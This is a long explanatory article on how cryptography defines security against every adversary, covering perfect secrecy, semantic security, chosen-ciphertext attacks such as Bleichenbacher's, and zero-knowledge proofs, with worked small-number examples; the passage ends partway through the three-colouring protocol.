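# Defining security and privacy against every adversary: semantic security, zero-knowledge and differential privacy, and whether AI alignment can be defined the same way

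## What does it mean to be secure against every adversary?

Cryptography is the study of keeping information secret or intact when someone is trying to read or change it. For most of its history, people considered a cipher good until someone broke it. The first mathematical definition of secrecy dates from 1949, but meeting it is impractical for most uses. Between 1982 and 2006, cryptographers wrote definitions that practical systems can meet, first for secret messages, then for proofs that reveal nothing except that a statement is true, and later for statistics about people. A system that meets one of these definitions resists every adversary of a stated kind, including adversaries nobody has thought of yet. Researchers now ask whether AI systems could have equally strong guarantees, in particular guarantees of alignment, meaning that a system does what people want.

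In the usual setting, Alice wants to send Bob a message, called the plaintext. She turns it into a ciphertext using an encryption algorithm and a key, a piece of data that only she and Bob have. Bob uses the key to recover the plaintext. Eve, an eavesdropper, sees the ciphertext.

### Attacks somebody tried, and all attacks

The linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs, in *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), complained that French experts were recommending wartime ciphers that a moderately experienced codebreaker would break within an hour. He described an enciphered dispatch that reached the war ministry one Sunday, when the official in charge of ciphers was away. The minister didn't know the key, so he asked a staff officer to try without it, and the officer deciphered the dispatch in a few hours.

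The second of Kerckhoffs's six requirements for a military cipher, now known as Kerckhoffs's principle, is that the system must not depend on secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. By secrecy he meant hiding the tables, dictionaries and machines, which pass through too many hands to stay hidden. The key must still be kept secret. In modern terms, the designer assumes that Eve knows every algorithm in use and lacks only the key. The Joy of Cryptography's *One-Time Pad and the Provable Security Mindset* adds that the principle doesn't require anyone to publish a design, only that the system stay secure if the design gets out.

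Suppose Eve knows the design of a cipher. No number of failed attacks can prove that she can't read the messages, because a single new attack could still break it. Reyzin observes in *Notes for BU CAS CS 538* that nobody can demonstrate security by example, which may be why Edgar Allan Poe's claim that "human ingenuity cannot concoct a cipher which human ingenuity cannot resolve" sounded plausible for so long. Claude Shannon wrote in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949) that designers built systems to resist all the known methods of codebreaking, which then led codebreakers to find new methods. He compared this to a game with two moves, in which the designer picks a system and the codebreaker, having seen it, picks an attack. Goldreich concludes in *Foundations of Cryptography* that a designer shouldn't assume anything about the attacker's strategy, since the attacker chooses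 it after the design is finished.

The claim "there exists a cipher that resists every attack" means the designer must choose the cipher before seeing the attack. Reordering it to "for every attack there exists a cipher that resists it" makes it close to worthless, because the designer can then see the attack first and patch the cipher to resist it. The same reordering can even change whether a statement is true, since for every number there exists a larger one, but there exists no number larger than every number.

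The order in which the key and the program are chosen also matters. For every key, there is a program that reads all messages sent under it, because the key can be written into the program's code. No cipher could satisfy a definition that ruled such programs out. So cryptographers fix the program first, then draw the key at random and ask how often the program succeeds.

### Perfect secrecy and its price

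Shannon's 1949 paper contains the first mathematical definition of secrecy. It grew out of a report of 1945 that, as Diffie (2015) recounts, carried the classification CONFIDENTIAL. Shannon treated Eve's knowledge as a set of probabilities. Before she intercepts anything she has some idea of which messages are likely. A cipher has perfect secrecy if the ciphertext leaves all those probabilities exactly where they were. For every message m, every ciphertext c that can occur, and every set of starting probabilities,

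Pr[message is m, given ciphertext c] = Pr[message is m].

Eve's computing power appears nowhere in this condition. If the probabilities do not move, unlimited time is no help to her.

The Caesar cipher fails this condition. It shifts every letter by the same secret amount, so it has only 26 keys. Shannon worked through a ciphertext whose plaintext began "creas". A codebreaker learned nothing from one intercepted letter, since every shift was equally likely. After three letters the true reading had a probability of 11%, after four 37%, and after five it was the only reading left.

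The one-time pad, which Gilbert Vernam patented in 1919, does achieve perfect secrecy. (According to The Joy of Cryptography, there is evidence that Frank Miller had the idea in 1882.) The key is a random string of bits as long as the message. To encrypt, Alice compares message and key position by position, writing 0 where the bits agree and 1 where they differ. This operation is called XOR, and doing it a second time with the same key undoes it. Say the message is 0110 and the key is 1011:

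- message 0110 XOR key 1011 = ciphertext 1101
- ciphertext 1101 XOR key 1011 = message 0110

Eve sees 1101. For each message she might suspect, exactly one key would explain what she sees:

| Message Eve considers | Key that turns it into 1101 |
|---|---|
| 0110 | 1011 |
| 0000 | 1101 |
| 1001 | 0100 |
| 1111 | 0010 |

The same goes for the other twelve messages. Alice picked each of the 16 keys with probability 1/16. Suppose Eve believed beforehand that the message was 0110 ("attack") with probability 70% and 1001 ("retreat") with probability 30%. The probability that the message is "attack" and encrypts to this ciphertext is 0.7 × 1/16, and for "retreat" it is 0.3 × 1/16. The ratio is still 70 to 30, so Eve has learned nothing about the message.

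All this holds only if Alice uses the key once. If she encrypts a second message, 0011, with the same key, the ciphertext is 1000. Eve can XOR the two ciphertexts, which cancels the key and leaves the XOR of the two messages, 1101 XOR 1000 = 0101. She then knows that the messages agree in their first and third bits and differ in their second and fourth.

Shannon proved that no scheme can achieve perfect secrecy with a key shorter than the message. Suppose Alice uses 3-bit keys for 4-bit messages, and all 16 messages are possible before Eve sees the ciphertext. Eve decrypts the ciphertext under each of the 8 possible keys, which gives her at most 8 different messages. She can rule out the other messages, of which there are at least 8. Their probability has dropped to zero, so secrecy is not perfect. The same argument applies to any scheme with fewer keys than messages. Perfect secrecy therefore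 requires at least as many keys as messages, and if the messages are all the strings of n bits, the key must have at least n bits too.

To send a gigabyte with perfect secrecy, Alice and Bob must first share a gigabyte of key in secret, and they can use that key only once. Shannon thought such systems suited correspondence between the highest levels of command, or cases with very few possible messages.

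### Why cryptographers limited Eve's time

A short key always leaks some information in principle, but Eve may never be able to extract it. In the proof, she ruled out messages by trying every key, which takes almost no time when there are only 8. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and a machine that tried a billion billion of them every second would need around ten trillion years to try them all.

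A large number of keys doesn't make a cipher secure by itself, though. A simple substitution cipher, which replaces each letter of the alphabet with another, has about 4 × 10²⁶ keys. Shannon calculated that a machine testing one key every microsecond would need trillions of years to try them all, but people solve these ciphers by hand. They guess a letter from how often it occurs, check the guess against the rest of the text, and recover the key piece by piece. If each test could halve the number of remaining keys, about 88 tests would be enough. It therefore makes sense to limit Eve's time but not her method.

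*Lecture 4* (Moraitaki and Pulling, 2026), notes from a course that the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser taught at MIT, describes what modern cryptography gave up to get around Shannon's result. Cryptographers consider only adversaries limited to efficient algorithms, accept a tiny amount of leakage where Shannon allowed none, and assume without proof that certain problems are hard.

An algorithm is efficient here if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the key length n, such as n² or n³. At n = 100, n³ is a million, while trying every key takes 2ⁿ steps, or about 10³⁰. An adversary is any efficient algorithm, and it may make random choices as it runs. This definition covers every attack that runs in polynomial time, so nobody has to list the possible attacks.

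### A game with one coin toss

If Alice and Bob can share only a short key, they might stretch it into a long string and use that as the pad. An algorithm that stretches a key this way is called a *pseudorandom generator*, and the key is its seed. The output isn't truly random, since a 4-bit seed has 16 possible values and so yields at most 16 different strings, however long they are. But Alice needs only that no efficient adversary can tell it from a random string.

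Cryptographers make "can tell" precise with a *security game*, an experiment with fixed rules. A referee tosses a coin. If it lands heads, the referee picks a random seed and gives the adversary the generator's output. If it lands tails, the referee gives the adversary a truly random string of the same length. The adversary answers "generator" or "random", and wins if the answer is right.

Anyone can win half the time by guessing, so we measure an adversary by its *advantage*, which is how often it answers "generator" when the string comes from the generator minus how often it gives that answer when the string is random. Blind guessing has an advantage of 0, and a perfect adversary has an advantage of 1.

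A toy generator might turn each 4-bit seed into a different 8-bit string. Slides from the University of Maryland show the obvious attack, in which Eve runs the generator on every seed (0000, 0001 and so on) and checks whether the string she was given appears. She always recognizes a generator string, and she mistakes a random string for one only if it happens to be among the 16 the generator can produce, which has probability 16/256, or 1/16. Her advantage is therefore 1 − 1/16, or about 0.94. This attack breaks any generator if Eve has enough time, but each extra bit of seed doubles the time she needs.

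The definition requires every efficient adversary's advantage to be *negligible*, meaning that for every constant c, it stays below 1/nᶜ once the seed length n is large enough. Requiring no advantage would be too strict, because an adversary can always guess a seed at random and check it, which gives an advantage of nearly 2⁻ⁿ. That is negligible, but an advantage of 1/n³ is not, because an efficient adversary has time for n³ attempts and can expect about one of them to succeed.

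The definition concerns the long run, so it can mislead about particular values of n. The function 1/n¹⁰⁰ is not negligible and 2⁻ⁿ is, yet 1/n¹⁰⁰ is vastly smaller at n = 100 and stays smaller until about n = 1,000. A proof that an attacker's advantage is negligible therefore doesn't show how long a key should be in practice. For that, cryptographers state concrete bounds. Slides from the University of L'Aquila give the example of a scheme where no attacker running for up to 2¹¹² clock cycles gains more than 2⁻⁶⁰ over guessing, roughly one part in a billion billion.

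Kalai (2025), in *Lecture 3*, defines encryption as secure if, for every adversary, some negligible function bounds how far its probability of success exceeds one half. The order of the words also matters here, because the bound comes after the adversary and so can depend on it. An attacker with more time may have a larger bound than one with less, as long as both bounds are negligible.

We can prove a statement about every efficient algorithm, including the infinitely many that nobody has written down, by *reduction*. Suppose Alice encrypts her message by XORing it with the generator's output. Suppose also that Eve can break this encryption, meaning that when she names two messages and Alice encrypts one of them at random, Eve picks the right one 60% of the time. We can then build a program D that uses Eve as a component to play the generator game.

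1. D receives a string from the referee and does not know where it came from.
2. D gets two messages from Eve, picks one at random, XORs it with the string and gives her the result.
3. If Eve picks the right message, D answers "generator". Otherwise it answers "random".

When the string is truly random, Eve sees a one-time pad encryption, so she is right exactly half the time whatever she does. When the string comes from the generator, she is right 60% of the time. D therefore has an advantage of 0.10, and it takes barely longer to run than Eve. If the generator is secure, no efficient D can have such an advantage, so no efficient Eve can be right 60% of the time.

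D doesn't depend on how Eve works, so the argument holds whether she uses letter frequencies or mathematics that nobody will discover for another fifty years. Shannon had already suggested building ciphers so that breaking one would require solving a problem known to be laborious, but he found it hard to make the ideas precise enough for theorems.

The reduction cannot prove that the generator itself is secure. A proof that secure generators exist would also prove P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but that no efficient method can find. Cryptographers instead assume that secure generators exist. Because of the reduction, they at least need to worry about only one well-studied problem rather than each cipher separately.

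### What a definition has to state

A definition of security has to state what the adversary may do, what counts as winning, and what baseline to measure the adversary against.

A security definition specifies what access the adversary has, as well as how much time. The proof for the one-time pad assumes that Eve sees only one ciphertext per key. The Joy of Cryptography lists things this Eve cannot do, such as altering the ciphertext on its way to Bob, timing the encryption or measuring how much power Alice's processor draws. If a real eavesdropper can do any of these, the theorem is still true but doesn't apply to her.

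It is easy to choose the wrong condition for an adversary to win. *CSE 107* (Heninger, 2026) lists possible meanings of "secure", from "no adversary can compute the key" to "no adversary can compute any function of the plaintext". A scheme that ignores its key and sends the message unencrypted meets the first definition. Requiring that Eve cannot recover the whole message is better, but still weak. *Randomness and Secrecy* (Blömer, 2006) describes a company that sends its staff the same encrypted sentence every morning, changing only the day's password. The cipher might make a random message hard to recover in full and still leak the password. Security is a stronger guarantee when Eve needs to learn less to win.

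The baseline is needed because Eve may already know something about the message. If the newspapers have made her 90% sure that it says "attack", she will be right 90% of the time without intercepting anything, and no cipher can prevent that. Perfect secrecy compares her probabilities after seeing the ciphertext with her probabilities before, and the generator game compares her success rate with a coin toss. In Goldreich's description of semantic security, the standard definition for encryption, whatever Eve can efficiently work out from the ciphertext, she could have worked out from the length of the message and what she knew before. For differential privacy, the baseline is the same statistical analysis run without one person's data.

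## What does semantic security say, and why did earlier ciphers fall short of it?

With the ciphers described so far, Alice and Bob must agree on a key in secret before they can talk. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman proposed public-key encryption, which removes this step. Bob generates a pair of keys, publishes one and keeps the other private. Anyone can encrypt a message to him with the public key, but decrypting it requires the private key. Public-key encryption requires a *trapdoor function*, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse without extra information called the trapdoor.

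The change also helps Eve, who can now encrypt any message exactly as Alice would. The early designers mostly tried to stop her from recovering whole messages, which turned out not to be enough.

### The knapsack scheme

Ralph Merkle and Hellman built one of the earliest public-key schemes on the knapsack problem, which is to find which numbers in a list add up to a given total. This is easy when each number is larger than the sum of all the earlier ones. Suppose Bob picks 2, 3, 7 and 15, and the total is 10. Then 15 is too big, and 7 must be included because 2 and 3 add up to only 5. That leaves 3, so the answer is 3 and 7.

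Bob disguises his list. He multiplies each number by a secret multiplier, 17, and keeps only the remainder after dividing by a secret modulus, 31 (written "mod 31"). The results, 3, 20, 26 and 7, form his public key. To send 0110, Alice adds the second and third numbers in the key and transmits 46. Bob multiplies 46 by 11, which undoes the multiplication by 17 because 17 × 11 = 187 = 1 mod 31. He gets 506 mod 31 = 10, which is 3 + 7, the sum of the second and third numbers in his original list, so he reads 0110.

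Eve has to find which of 3, 20, 26 and 7 add up to 46. For a list of 100 numbers, the best general method took around 2⁵⁰ steps, according to Odlyzko's *The Rise and Fall of Knapsack Cryptosystems*. The knapsack scheme could also run more than a hundred times faster than RSA. Adi Shamir argued in *The Cryptographic Security of Compact Knapsacks* that, under certain assumptions, finding the hidden trapdoors was as hard as solving general knapsack problems.

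The cipher had already raised suspicion because it leaked information about the message. In the example, the total 46 is even, and only the first and last numbers on the public list are odd, so Alice must have used both or neither. Eve therefore knows that the first and last bits of the message are the same. Odlyzko writes that nobody ever found a use for this one bit of information, but that experts distrusted the cipher for revealing it.

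In the spring of 1982 Shamir announced an efficient attack, which he published as *A Polynomial Time Algorithm for Breaking the Basic Merkle-Hellman Cryptosystem* (1983). Call Bob's undoing multiplier U (11 in the example) and his modulus M (31). Multiplying a public number a by U and taking away some whole number k of Ms leaves a secret number b, so aU − kM = b. Dividing by aM gives

U/M − k/a = b/(aM).

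For a list of 100 numbers of the recommended sizes, the right-hand side is below roughly 2⁻³⁰⁰ for the five smallest secret numbers, so the five fractions k/a must be almost equal. Eve knows the a's, and usually only one set of k's brings the fractions this close. Shamir found the k's with an existing algorithm for equations in whole numbers. The k's give Eve a good estimate of U/M, and she can then pick a nearby fraction that turns the public list back into an easy one, without finding Bob's actual numbers. She doesn't know which five public numbers to use, but there are few enough choices to try them all.

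The knapsack problem is NP-complete, so an efficient method for solving every instance would prove P = NP. But NP-completeness only concerns the hardest instances, and Bob's lists weren't typical, because each was a disguised version of an easy list.

### What unpadded RSA gives away

RSA, which Ron Rivest, Shamir and Leonard Adleman published in 1977, has held up much better. Bob publishes N, the product of two large secret primes, and an exponent e. Alice encrypts a message M as C = Mᵉ mod N, and Bob recovers M as Cᵈ mod N, using a private exponent d that he computes from the primes. With N = 7 × 11 = 77, he could use e = 7 and d = 43. If 2 stands for "attack" and 4 for "retreat", "attack" encrypts to 2⁷ = 128 ≡ 51 mod 77, and "retreat" encrypts to 60.

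*Twenty Years of Attacks on the RSA Cryptosystem* (Boneh, 1999) found no devastating attack on RSA when people use it properly, but the use just described isn't proper. *RSA Problem* (Rivest and Kaliski) stresses that RSA assumes the function is hard to reverse when M is a random number from the whole range. If M comes from a short list, Eve can encrypt every entry. Having intercepted 51, she encrypts 2, gets 51, and knows for certain that the message is "attack", without reversing the function.

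RSA also leaks information about messages that Eve could never guess. A number is a *quadratic residue* modulo a prime if some square number leaves the same remainder when divided by that prime. The residues modulo 7 are 1, 2 and 4, and those modulo 11 are 1, 3, 4, 5 and 9. For each of Bob's two primes, a number scores +1 if it is a residue modulo that prime and −1 if it isn't. The product of the two scores is the number's *Jacobi symbol*, which anyone can compute quickly, even without knowing the primes.

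RSA exponents are always odd, and raising a number to an odd power doesn't change its Jacobi symbol, so the ciphertext has the same symbol as the message. "Attack" is encoded as 2, which is a quadratic residue modulo 7 but not modulo 11, so its symbol is −1. Its ciphertext, 51, also has symbol −1. "Retreat" and its ciphertext, 60, both have symbol +1.

One leaked bit can ruin an application. Rivest, Shamir and Adleman designed a way to play poker over the telephone with encrypted cards, but Richard Lipton showed that players could compute one bit of information about cards they weren't supposed to see. If the cards that aren't quadratic residues are mostly low, Bob can use that bit to pick high cards for himself and low cards for Alice, according to lecture slides from Purdue University (2005).

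Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali, then graduate students at Berkeley, wanted a poker game in which no such bit could leak. *Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker* (1982) compared a trapdoor function to a handkerchief over the face. You would still recognize your mother, and you could see how tall a stranger was. Similarly, a function that is hard to reverse in general may be easy to reverse on special messages, such as English sentences, and may reveal partial information about all the others.

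Even a proof might not help with the special messages. Michael Rabin had proposed encrypting M as M² mod N and had proved that reversing this is as hard as factoring N. In his proof, Eve has a box that finds square roots modulo N. Suppose N is 77. She picks 2, squares it and feeds 4 to the box. The square roots of 4 modulo 77 are 2, 9, 68 and 75. If the box returns 9, she computes 9 − 2 = 7, a factor of 77. Now suppose the box works only when one of the roots is an English sentence. If Eve squares a sentence, she gets back the same sentence, which doesn't help her. If she squares a random number, almost certainly none of its roots is a sentence and the box returns nothing. So a box could decrypt every English message and still not help her factor N.

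### The definition

Semantic security requires that whatever Eve can efficiently compute about a message from its ciphertext, she could also have computed without the ciphertext. Goldreich writes this out in full. For every efficient algorithm A there must be an efficient algorithm A′ such that, however Alice's message X comes about and whatever the functions f and h are (as long as their outputs aren't enormous),

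Pr[A(public key, encryption of X, length of X, h(X)) = f(X)] < Pr[A′(length of X, h(X)) = f(X)] + 1/p(n)

for every polynomial p and all sufficiently long keys. Here f(X) is what Eve wants to know, for example whether the message mentions a date, and h(X) is whatever she knows already. A sees the ciphertext and A′ doesn't, yet A may succeed only negligibly more often. Both receive the length of the message, because a ciphertext always reveals something about it.

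The 1982 definition covered only yes-or-no properties that are easy to compute, and the proof assumed that all messages were equally likely. In *Probabilistic Encryption*, Goldwasser and Micali (1984) extended the definition to every function f of the message and every probability distribution over messages. They also let Eve choose f after seeing the public key. The definition covers every function because nobody can foresee which fact about a message will matter in a given application.

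It is awkward to check a scheme against every possible f, so cryptographers usually work with a game.

1. The referee generates a key pair and gives Eve the public key.
2. Eve names two messages of the same length, m₀ and m₁.
3. The referee tosses a coin, encrypts one of the two and gives her the ciphertext.
4. Eve says which message it was.

Her advantage is defined as in the generator game, with the answer "m₁" in place of "generator". A scheme has *indistinguishable encryptions* if every efficient adversary's advantage is negligible. This property is equivalent to semantic security. *GM-Security and Semantic Security Revisited* (Dodis and Ruhl, 1999) gives a short proof for a slightly modified definition.

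The game rules out every *deterministic* public-key scheme, in which the same message under the same key always gives the same ciphertext. Eve names any two messages of equal length, m₀ and m₁, and receives a ciphertext c. She encrypts m₀ herself with the public key and answers "m₀" if the result is c and "m₁" otherwise. If the referee encrypted m₀, the results match because the scheme is deterministic. If the referee encrypted m₁, they can't match, because otherwise Bob couldn't tell which message c stood for. With a single encryption, Eve is right every time, so her advantage is 1.

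This proof applies to every deterministic public-key scheme, including unpadded RSA, Rabin's scheme and the knapsack schemes, because it doesn't depend on the mathematics inside them. It doesn't apply to the one-time pad, which is also deterministic, because Eve doesn't have the key and so can't run the encryption herself. Adding a little randomness to a public-key scheme isn't enough to make it secure. If Alice mixes 20 random bits into each message, Eve can try them all with about a million encryptions.

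### Encrypting with squares

Sending even one bit safely with a trapdoor function is surprisingly hard. Alice could hide the bit at an agreed position in a long random number and encrypt that number, but the result might still reveal the bit, because a function can be hard to reverse and still reveal particular bits of its input. Goldwasser and Micali's example is gˣ mod p, where p is a large prime and g a suitably chosen number. No efficient way of recovering x was known, but the last bit of x is 0 exactly when gˣ is a quadratic residue modulo p, which is easy to test.

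They turned the same test into a cipher. Anyone can recognize a quadratic residue modulo a single prime, but recognizing one modulo N = pq seems to require knowing p and q. Bob publishes N and a number y that is a non-residue modulo both primes. For each bit of her message, Alice picks a fresh random r that shares no factor with N. She sends r² mod N if the bit is 0 and yr² mod N if it is 1.

Take N = 77 and y = 24. Dividing 24 by 7 leaves 3, and dividing it by 11 leaves 2, both non-residues.

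| Bit | Ciphertext with r = 2 | Ciphertext with r = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 9 |
| 1 | 24 × 4 = 96 = 19 mod 77 | 24 × 9 = 216 = 62 mod 77 |

To decrypt, Bob tests whether a number is a residue modulo a prime p. He raises the number, which p must not divide, to the power (p − 1)/2 modulo p. The result is 1 if the number is a residue and −1 if it isn't. The exponent is 3 when p is 7 and 5 when p is 11.

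- For the ciphertext 4, he finds 4³ = 64 = 1 mod 7 and 4⁵ = 1024 = 1 mod 11. It is a residue for both primes, so the bit is 0.
- For the ciphertext 19, which leaves 5 on division by 7 and 8 on division by 11, he finds 5³ = 125 = −1 mod 7 and 8⁵ = 32,768 = −1 mod 11. It is a non-residue for both, so the bit is 1.

(The 1982 and 1984 papers both print the decryption rule with the two bits swapped.)

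The Jacobi symbol doesn't help Eve here, because it is +1 both for 4, which scores +1 for both primes, and for 19, which scores −1 for both. That is why y has to be a non-residue for both primes. Of the 30 numbers below 77 that have no factor in common with it and have symbol +1, 15 are encryptions of 0 and 15 are encryptions of 1.

### From one bit to long messages

The security proof assumes that, when N is the product of two large random primes, no efficient algorithm can tell quadratic residues modulo N from non-residues among the numbers with Jacobi symbol +1. Gauss discussed this problem in 1801. The proof is almost immediate for a one-bit message, because telling an encryption of 0 from an encryption of 1 is the same task as telling a residue from a non-residue.

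Goldwasser and Micali proved that, for a given N, the problem can't be hard for a few unlucky numbers and easy for most, as it was with the knapsacks. Suppose Eve has a program that answers "residue" for 52% of residues and 50% of non-residues, and she wants to classify a number q. She multiplies q by many random squares. If q is a residue, the products are random residues, and if it isn't, they are random non-residues. After 40,000 products, the share of "residue" answers will almost certainly be within one percentage point of either 52% or 50%, so she can tell which kind of number q is. A program with even a slight edge on average would therefore solve the problem for every number modulo that N.

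For longer messages they used a step-by-step method, now called a *hybrid argument*. Suppose Eve can distinguish encryptions of 0110 from encryptions of 1001, answering "1001" 40% of the time for the former and 60% for the latter. Change one message into the other a bit at a time:

0110 → 1110 → 1010 → 1000 → 1001

Over the whole chain, the frequency of that answer rises by 20 percentage points. The chain has four steps, so at least one must account for 5 points or more. Anyone can find that step by encrypting each of the five messages many times and counting Eve's answers. Suppose it is the step from 1010 to 1000, where only the third bit changes.

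Now suppose we have a number z that may be a residue or a non-residue. We encrypt 1, 0 and 0 with the public key and put z in third place, between the two zeros. Eve then sees an encryption of 1010 if z is a non-residue and of 1000 if it is a residue. Her answers differ in frequency by at least 5 points between the two cases, so we can use them to classify z, which by assumption no efficient algorithm can do.

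If nobody can gain more than ε on one bit, nobody can gain more than ℓ × ε on a message of ℓ bits. With ε = 2⁻⁶⁰ and a million bits, that limit is still about one in a trillion.

The scheme is very wasteful because it encrypts each bit as a number as long as N. With an N of 2,048 bits, a one-kilobyte message grows to about two megabytes. Blum and Goldwasser, in *An Efficient Probabilistic Public-Key Encryption Scheme Which Hides All Partial Information*, soon showed that semantic security doesn't require this much expansion. Their scheme is about as efficient as RSA and is secure if factoring is hard.

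### When Eve can ask for decryptions

So far Eve has only listened, but Goldwasser and Micali warned in 1984 that eavesdropping is just the most obvious attack, and their scheme fails against a more active one. If Eve intercepts 19, she can multiply it by 9 to get 171 = 17 mod 77, a different ciphertext that encrypts the same bit. If she can persuade Bob to decrypt 17 as an apparently unrelated message, she learns the bit in 19. She can also turn Alice's 1 into a 0 without reading it, by multiplying 19 by Bob's public 24 to get 71 mod 77.

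*Chosen-ciphertext security* covers this by letting Eve ask the referee to decrypt any ciphertext except her challenge, both before and after she receives it. The game is otherwise the same, and her advantage must still be negligible.

In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher showed that web servers were doing something close to decrypting messages for an enemy. The servers used SSL, the protocol that protected web traffic, in which a browser could send the server a session key encrypted with RSA. The browser first padded the key with random bits, so Eve could no longer test guesses. Under the padding standard, PKCS #1, every padded message began with a fixed 16-bit block containing "02". Some servers replied with an error message when they decrypted something that didn't begin this way.

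RSA lets Eve multiply a message she can't read. If C encrypts M, then sᵉC mod N encrypts sM mod N. In the small example, 51 encrypts 2 and 3⁷ = 31 mod 77, so 51 × 31 = 41 mod 77 encrypts 6. Eve records a ciphertext, picks a number s, sends the server the altered version and watches for the error. Usually the server returns one, but when it doesn't, she knows that sM mod N begins with the right 16 bits. That puts sM mod N in a narrow range, which rules out most values of M. Later choices of s rule out more, until one value is left. For a 1,024-bit key this takes around a million messages. Bleichenbacher's *Chosen Ciphertext Attacks Against Protocols Based on the RSA Encryption Standard PKCS* describes this attack, which needs only one bit of information from each reply.

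The next version of the standard added a padding method, OAEP, intended to resist chosen-ciphertext attacks. But an implementation that reveals whether decryption failed before or during the integrity check can still be vulnerable to a similar attack that needs far fewer messages.

Chosen-ciphertext security has since become the usual target for public-key encryption. It was the design goal for ML-KEM, a key-agreement standard that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published in 2024 and that should also resist quantum computers. ML-KEM delivers a random 256-bit key instead of a message Alice chooses, so the game changes slightly. Eve receives a ciphertext along with either the key inside it or an unrelated random string, and has to say which, while the referee decrypts any other ciphertext for her. The security proof assumes that a problem about noisy linear equations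 is hard and treats the scheme's hash functions as perfectly random.

ML-KEM starts from a scheme that is secure only against eavesdroppers. Alice picks a random 256-bit value and derives both the shared key and all the randomness for the encryption from it. After decrypting, Bob can therefore repeat her encryption and compare the result with the ciphertext he received. If they differ, someone has tampered with the ciphertext, and his machine outputs a random-looking key, useless to Eve, rather than an error.

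## How can a proof convince someone and reveal nothing else?

Encryption lets Bob read Alice's whole message and hides it from everyone else. Sometimes Alice wants Bob to learn only one fact about a secret. For example, she may want to convince him that the birth date on her identity card makes her an adult, without showing him the card. A *zero-knowledge proof* lets her convince Bob that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

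This looks contradictory, because people normally convince each other by giving reasons, and the reasons contain more than the conclusion. Take the public key from Goldwasser and Micali's encryption scheme, N = 77 and y = 24, and suppose that it belongs to Alice. She wants to convince Bob that 24 is a non-residue, so that no square equals 24 mod 77. The obvious proof is to tell him that 77 = 7 × 11, after which he can check for himself. But anyone who has the factors can also read every message encrypted to her. (With a key of realistic size, Bob couldn't find them alone.)

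### Proofs that need a conversation

In *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems* (1985), Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff contrasted proofs written in a book with proofs explained in class, where the audience asks the lecturer questions. They let the verifier ask random questions and accepted a tiny probability of error.

In the example, Bob picks a random r and secretly tosses a coin. For heads he sends Alice r² mod 77, and for tails he sends 24r² mod 77. If r = 3, he sends 9 or 62. Alice knows the factors of 77, so she can test whether the number is a residue and tell Bob how his coin landed. If 24 were a residue after all, 24r² would be a random residue just like r², so the number would contain no information about the coin. Alice could only guess, however powerful her computer, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be less than one in a million.

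An *interactive proof* must satisfy two conditions, here for a statement of length n, every constant k and all large enough n:

- *Completeness*: if the statement is true and both sides follow the protocol, the verifier accepts with probability at least 1 − 1/nᵏ.
- *Soundness*: if the statement is false, the verifier accepts with probability at most 1/nᵏ, whatever strategy the prover uses.

Soundness holds against every adversary, and the adversary is now the prover, who has unlimited computing time. Bob doesn't have to trust her or know what program she runs, as long as his own coin is fair.

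Goldreich (2019) writes in *Preface to Shafi & Silvio's book* that most researchers didn't understand the work for three years. The conference that accepted it in 1985 put it in a session on formal verification, which he takes as a sign that the committee misunderstood it too.

### What Bob could have produced alone

If Bob follows the rules, he learns nothing from Alice's answers, because he already knows how his coin landed. But suppose he intercepts the number 19, a ciphertext meant for Alice, and sends it to her as if he had made it himself. She replies "tails", so he knows that the encrypted bit is 1. He can use her answers to decrypt other ciphertexts he intercepts in the same way. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff pointed out this kind of cheating in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (1989). In the repaired protocol, Bob must first show that he knows how he made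 his number.

A definition of "reveals nothing" therefore has to cover verifiers who break the rules. It compares what Bob sees with what he could have produced on his own. Bob's *view* consists of the messages he receives and his own random choices. A protocol is zero-knowledge if for every efficient verifier V there is an efficient algorithm S, the *simulator*, such that for every true statement x and anything h that V already knows,

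output of S(x, h) ≈ view of V(x, h) when talking to the prover.

Here ≈ means that no efficient algorithm can tell the two sides apart with more than a negligible advantage. The simulator S never talks to Alice and doesn't have her secret, so whatever Bob can work out after the conversation, he could have worked out without it by running S. Semantic security is defined by the same kind of comparison, and *How To Simulate It* (Lindell, 2017) treats simulation as the idea behind both definitions.

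The 1985 paper illustrates this with a reporter who is thinking of phoning a police officer about a crime. If he could write out their conversation himself, he wouldn't need to call. The paper also measures leakage in bits, and a zero-knowledge proof leaks zero. If the reporter could produce a realistic conversation one time in four, the officer would tell him at most two bits.

If anyone can produce a convincing conversation without knowing the secret, why should Bob believe Alice? If the proof is a single message, he shouldn't. Suppose one message from Alice could prove a statement in zero-knowledge. A simulator could then write an acceptable message whenever the statement was true, but if the statement was false, soundness would mean that practically no acceptable message existed. Bob could run the simulator, check its output and settle the question without Alice. Goldreich, Micali and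 Wigderson, in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*, note that single-message zero-knowledge proofs exist only for statements the verifier could efficiently decide alone.

Bob is convinced because Alice has to commit herself before she hears his question. A simulator can choose the question first and write the rest of the conversation to fit. Bob could have made up a record of the conversation this way, so showing it to other people won't convince them.

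### Three colours and locked boxes

Goldreich and his co-authors built a protocol around a colouring puzzle. A graph is a set of points, some of which are joined by lines called edges. The puzzle is to give each point one of three colours so that the two ends of every edge differ. Take the points A, B, C and D, with edges AB, AC, BC, BD and CD. Alice has a solution, in which A and D are red, B is green and C is blue. In one round of the protocol:

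1. Alice shuffles the names of the colours at random. Say red becomes blue, green becomes red and blue becomes green. Now A and D are blue, B is red and C is green.
2. She locks each point's colour in a separate box, writes the point's name on it and gives Bob all the boxes.
3. Bob picks an edge at random, say CD.
4. Alice gives him the keys to those two boxes. He finds green and blue, which differ, so he continues to the next round.

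Bob sees two different colours, and because of the shuffle all six ordered pairs are equally likely. He could have picked such a pair at random himself. Alice has to shuffle again in every round, because otherwise Bob could ask about one edge after another and piece together her solution.

If the graph has no valid colouring, at least one edge must fail the test however Alice fills the boxes. With 100 edges, Bob picks a bad edge with probability at least 1/100, so a cheating Alice passes a round with probability at most 0.99. Her chance of passing 1,000 rounds is at most 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. The paper sets the number of rounds to the square of the number of edges, here 10,000, which brings the chance below 10⁻⁴³.

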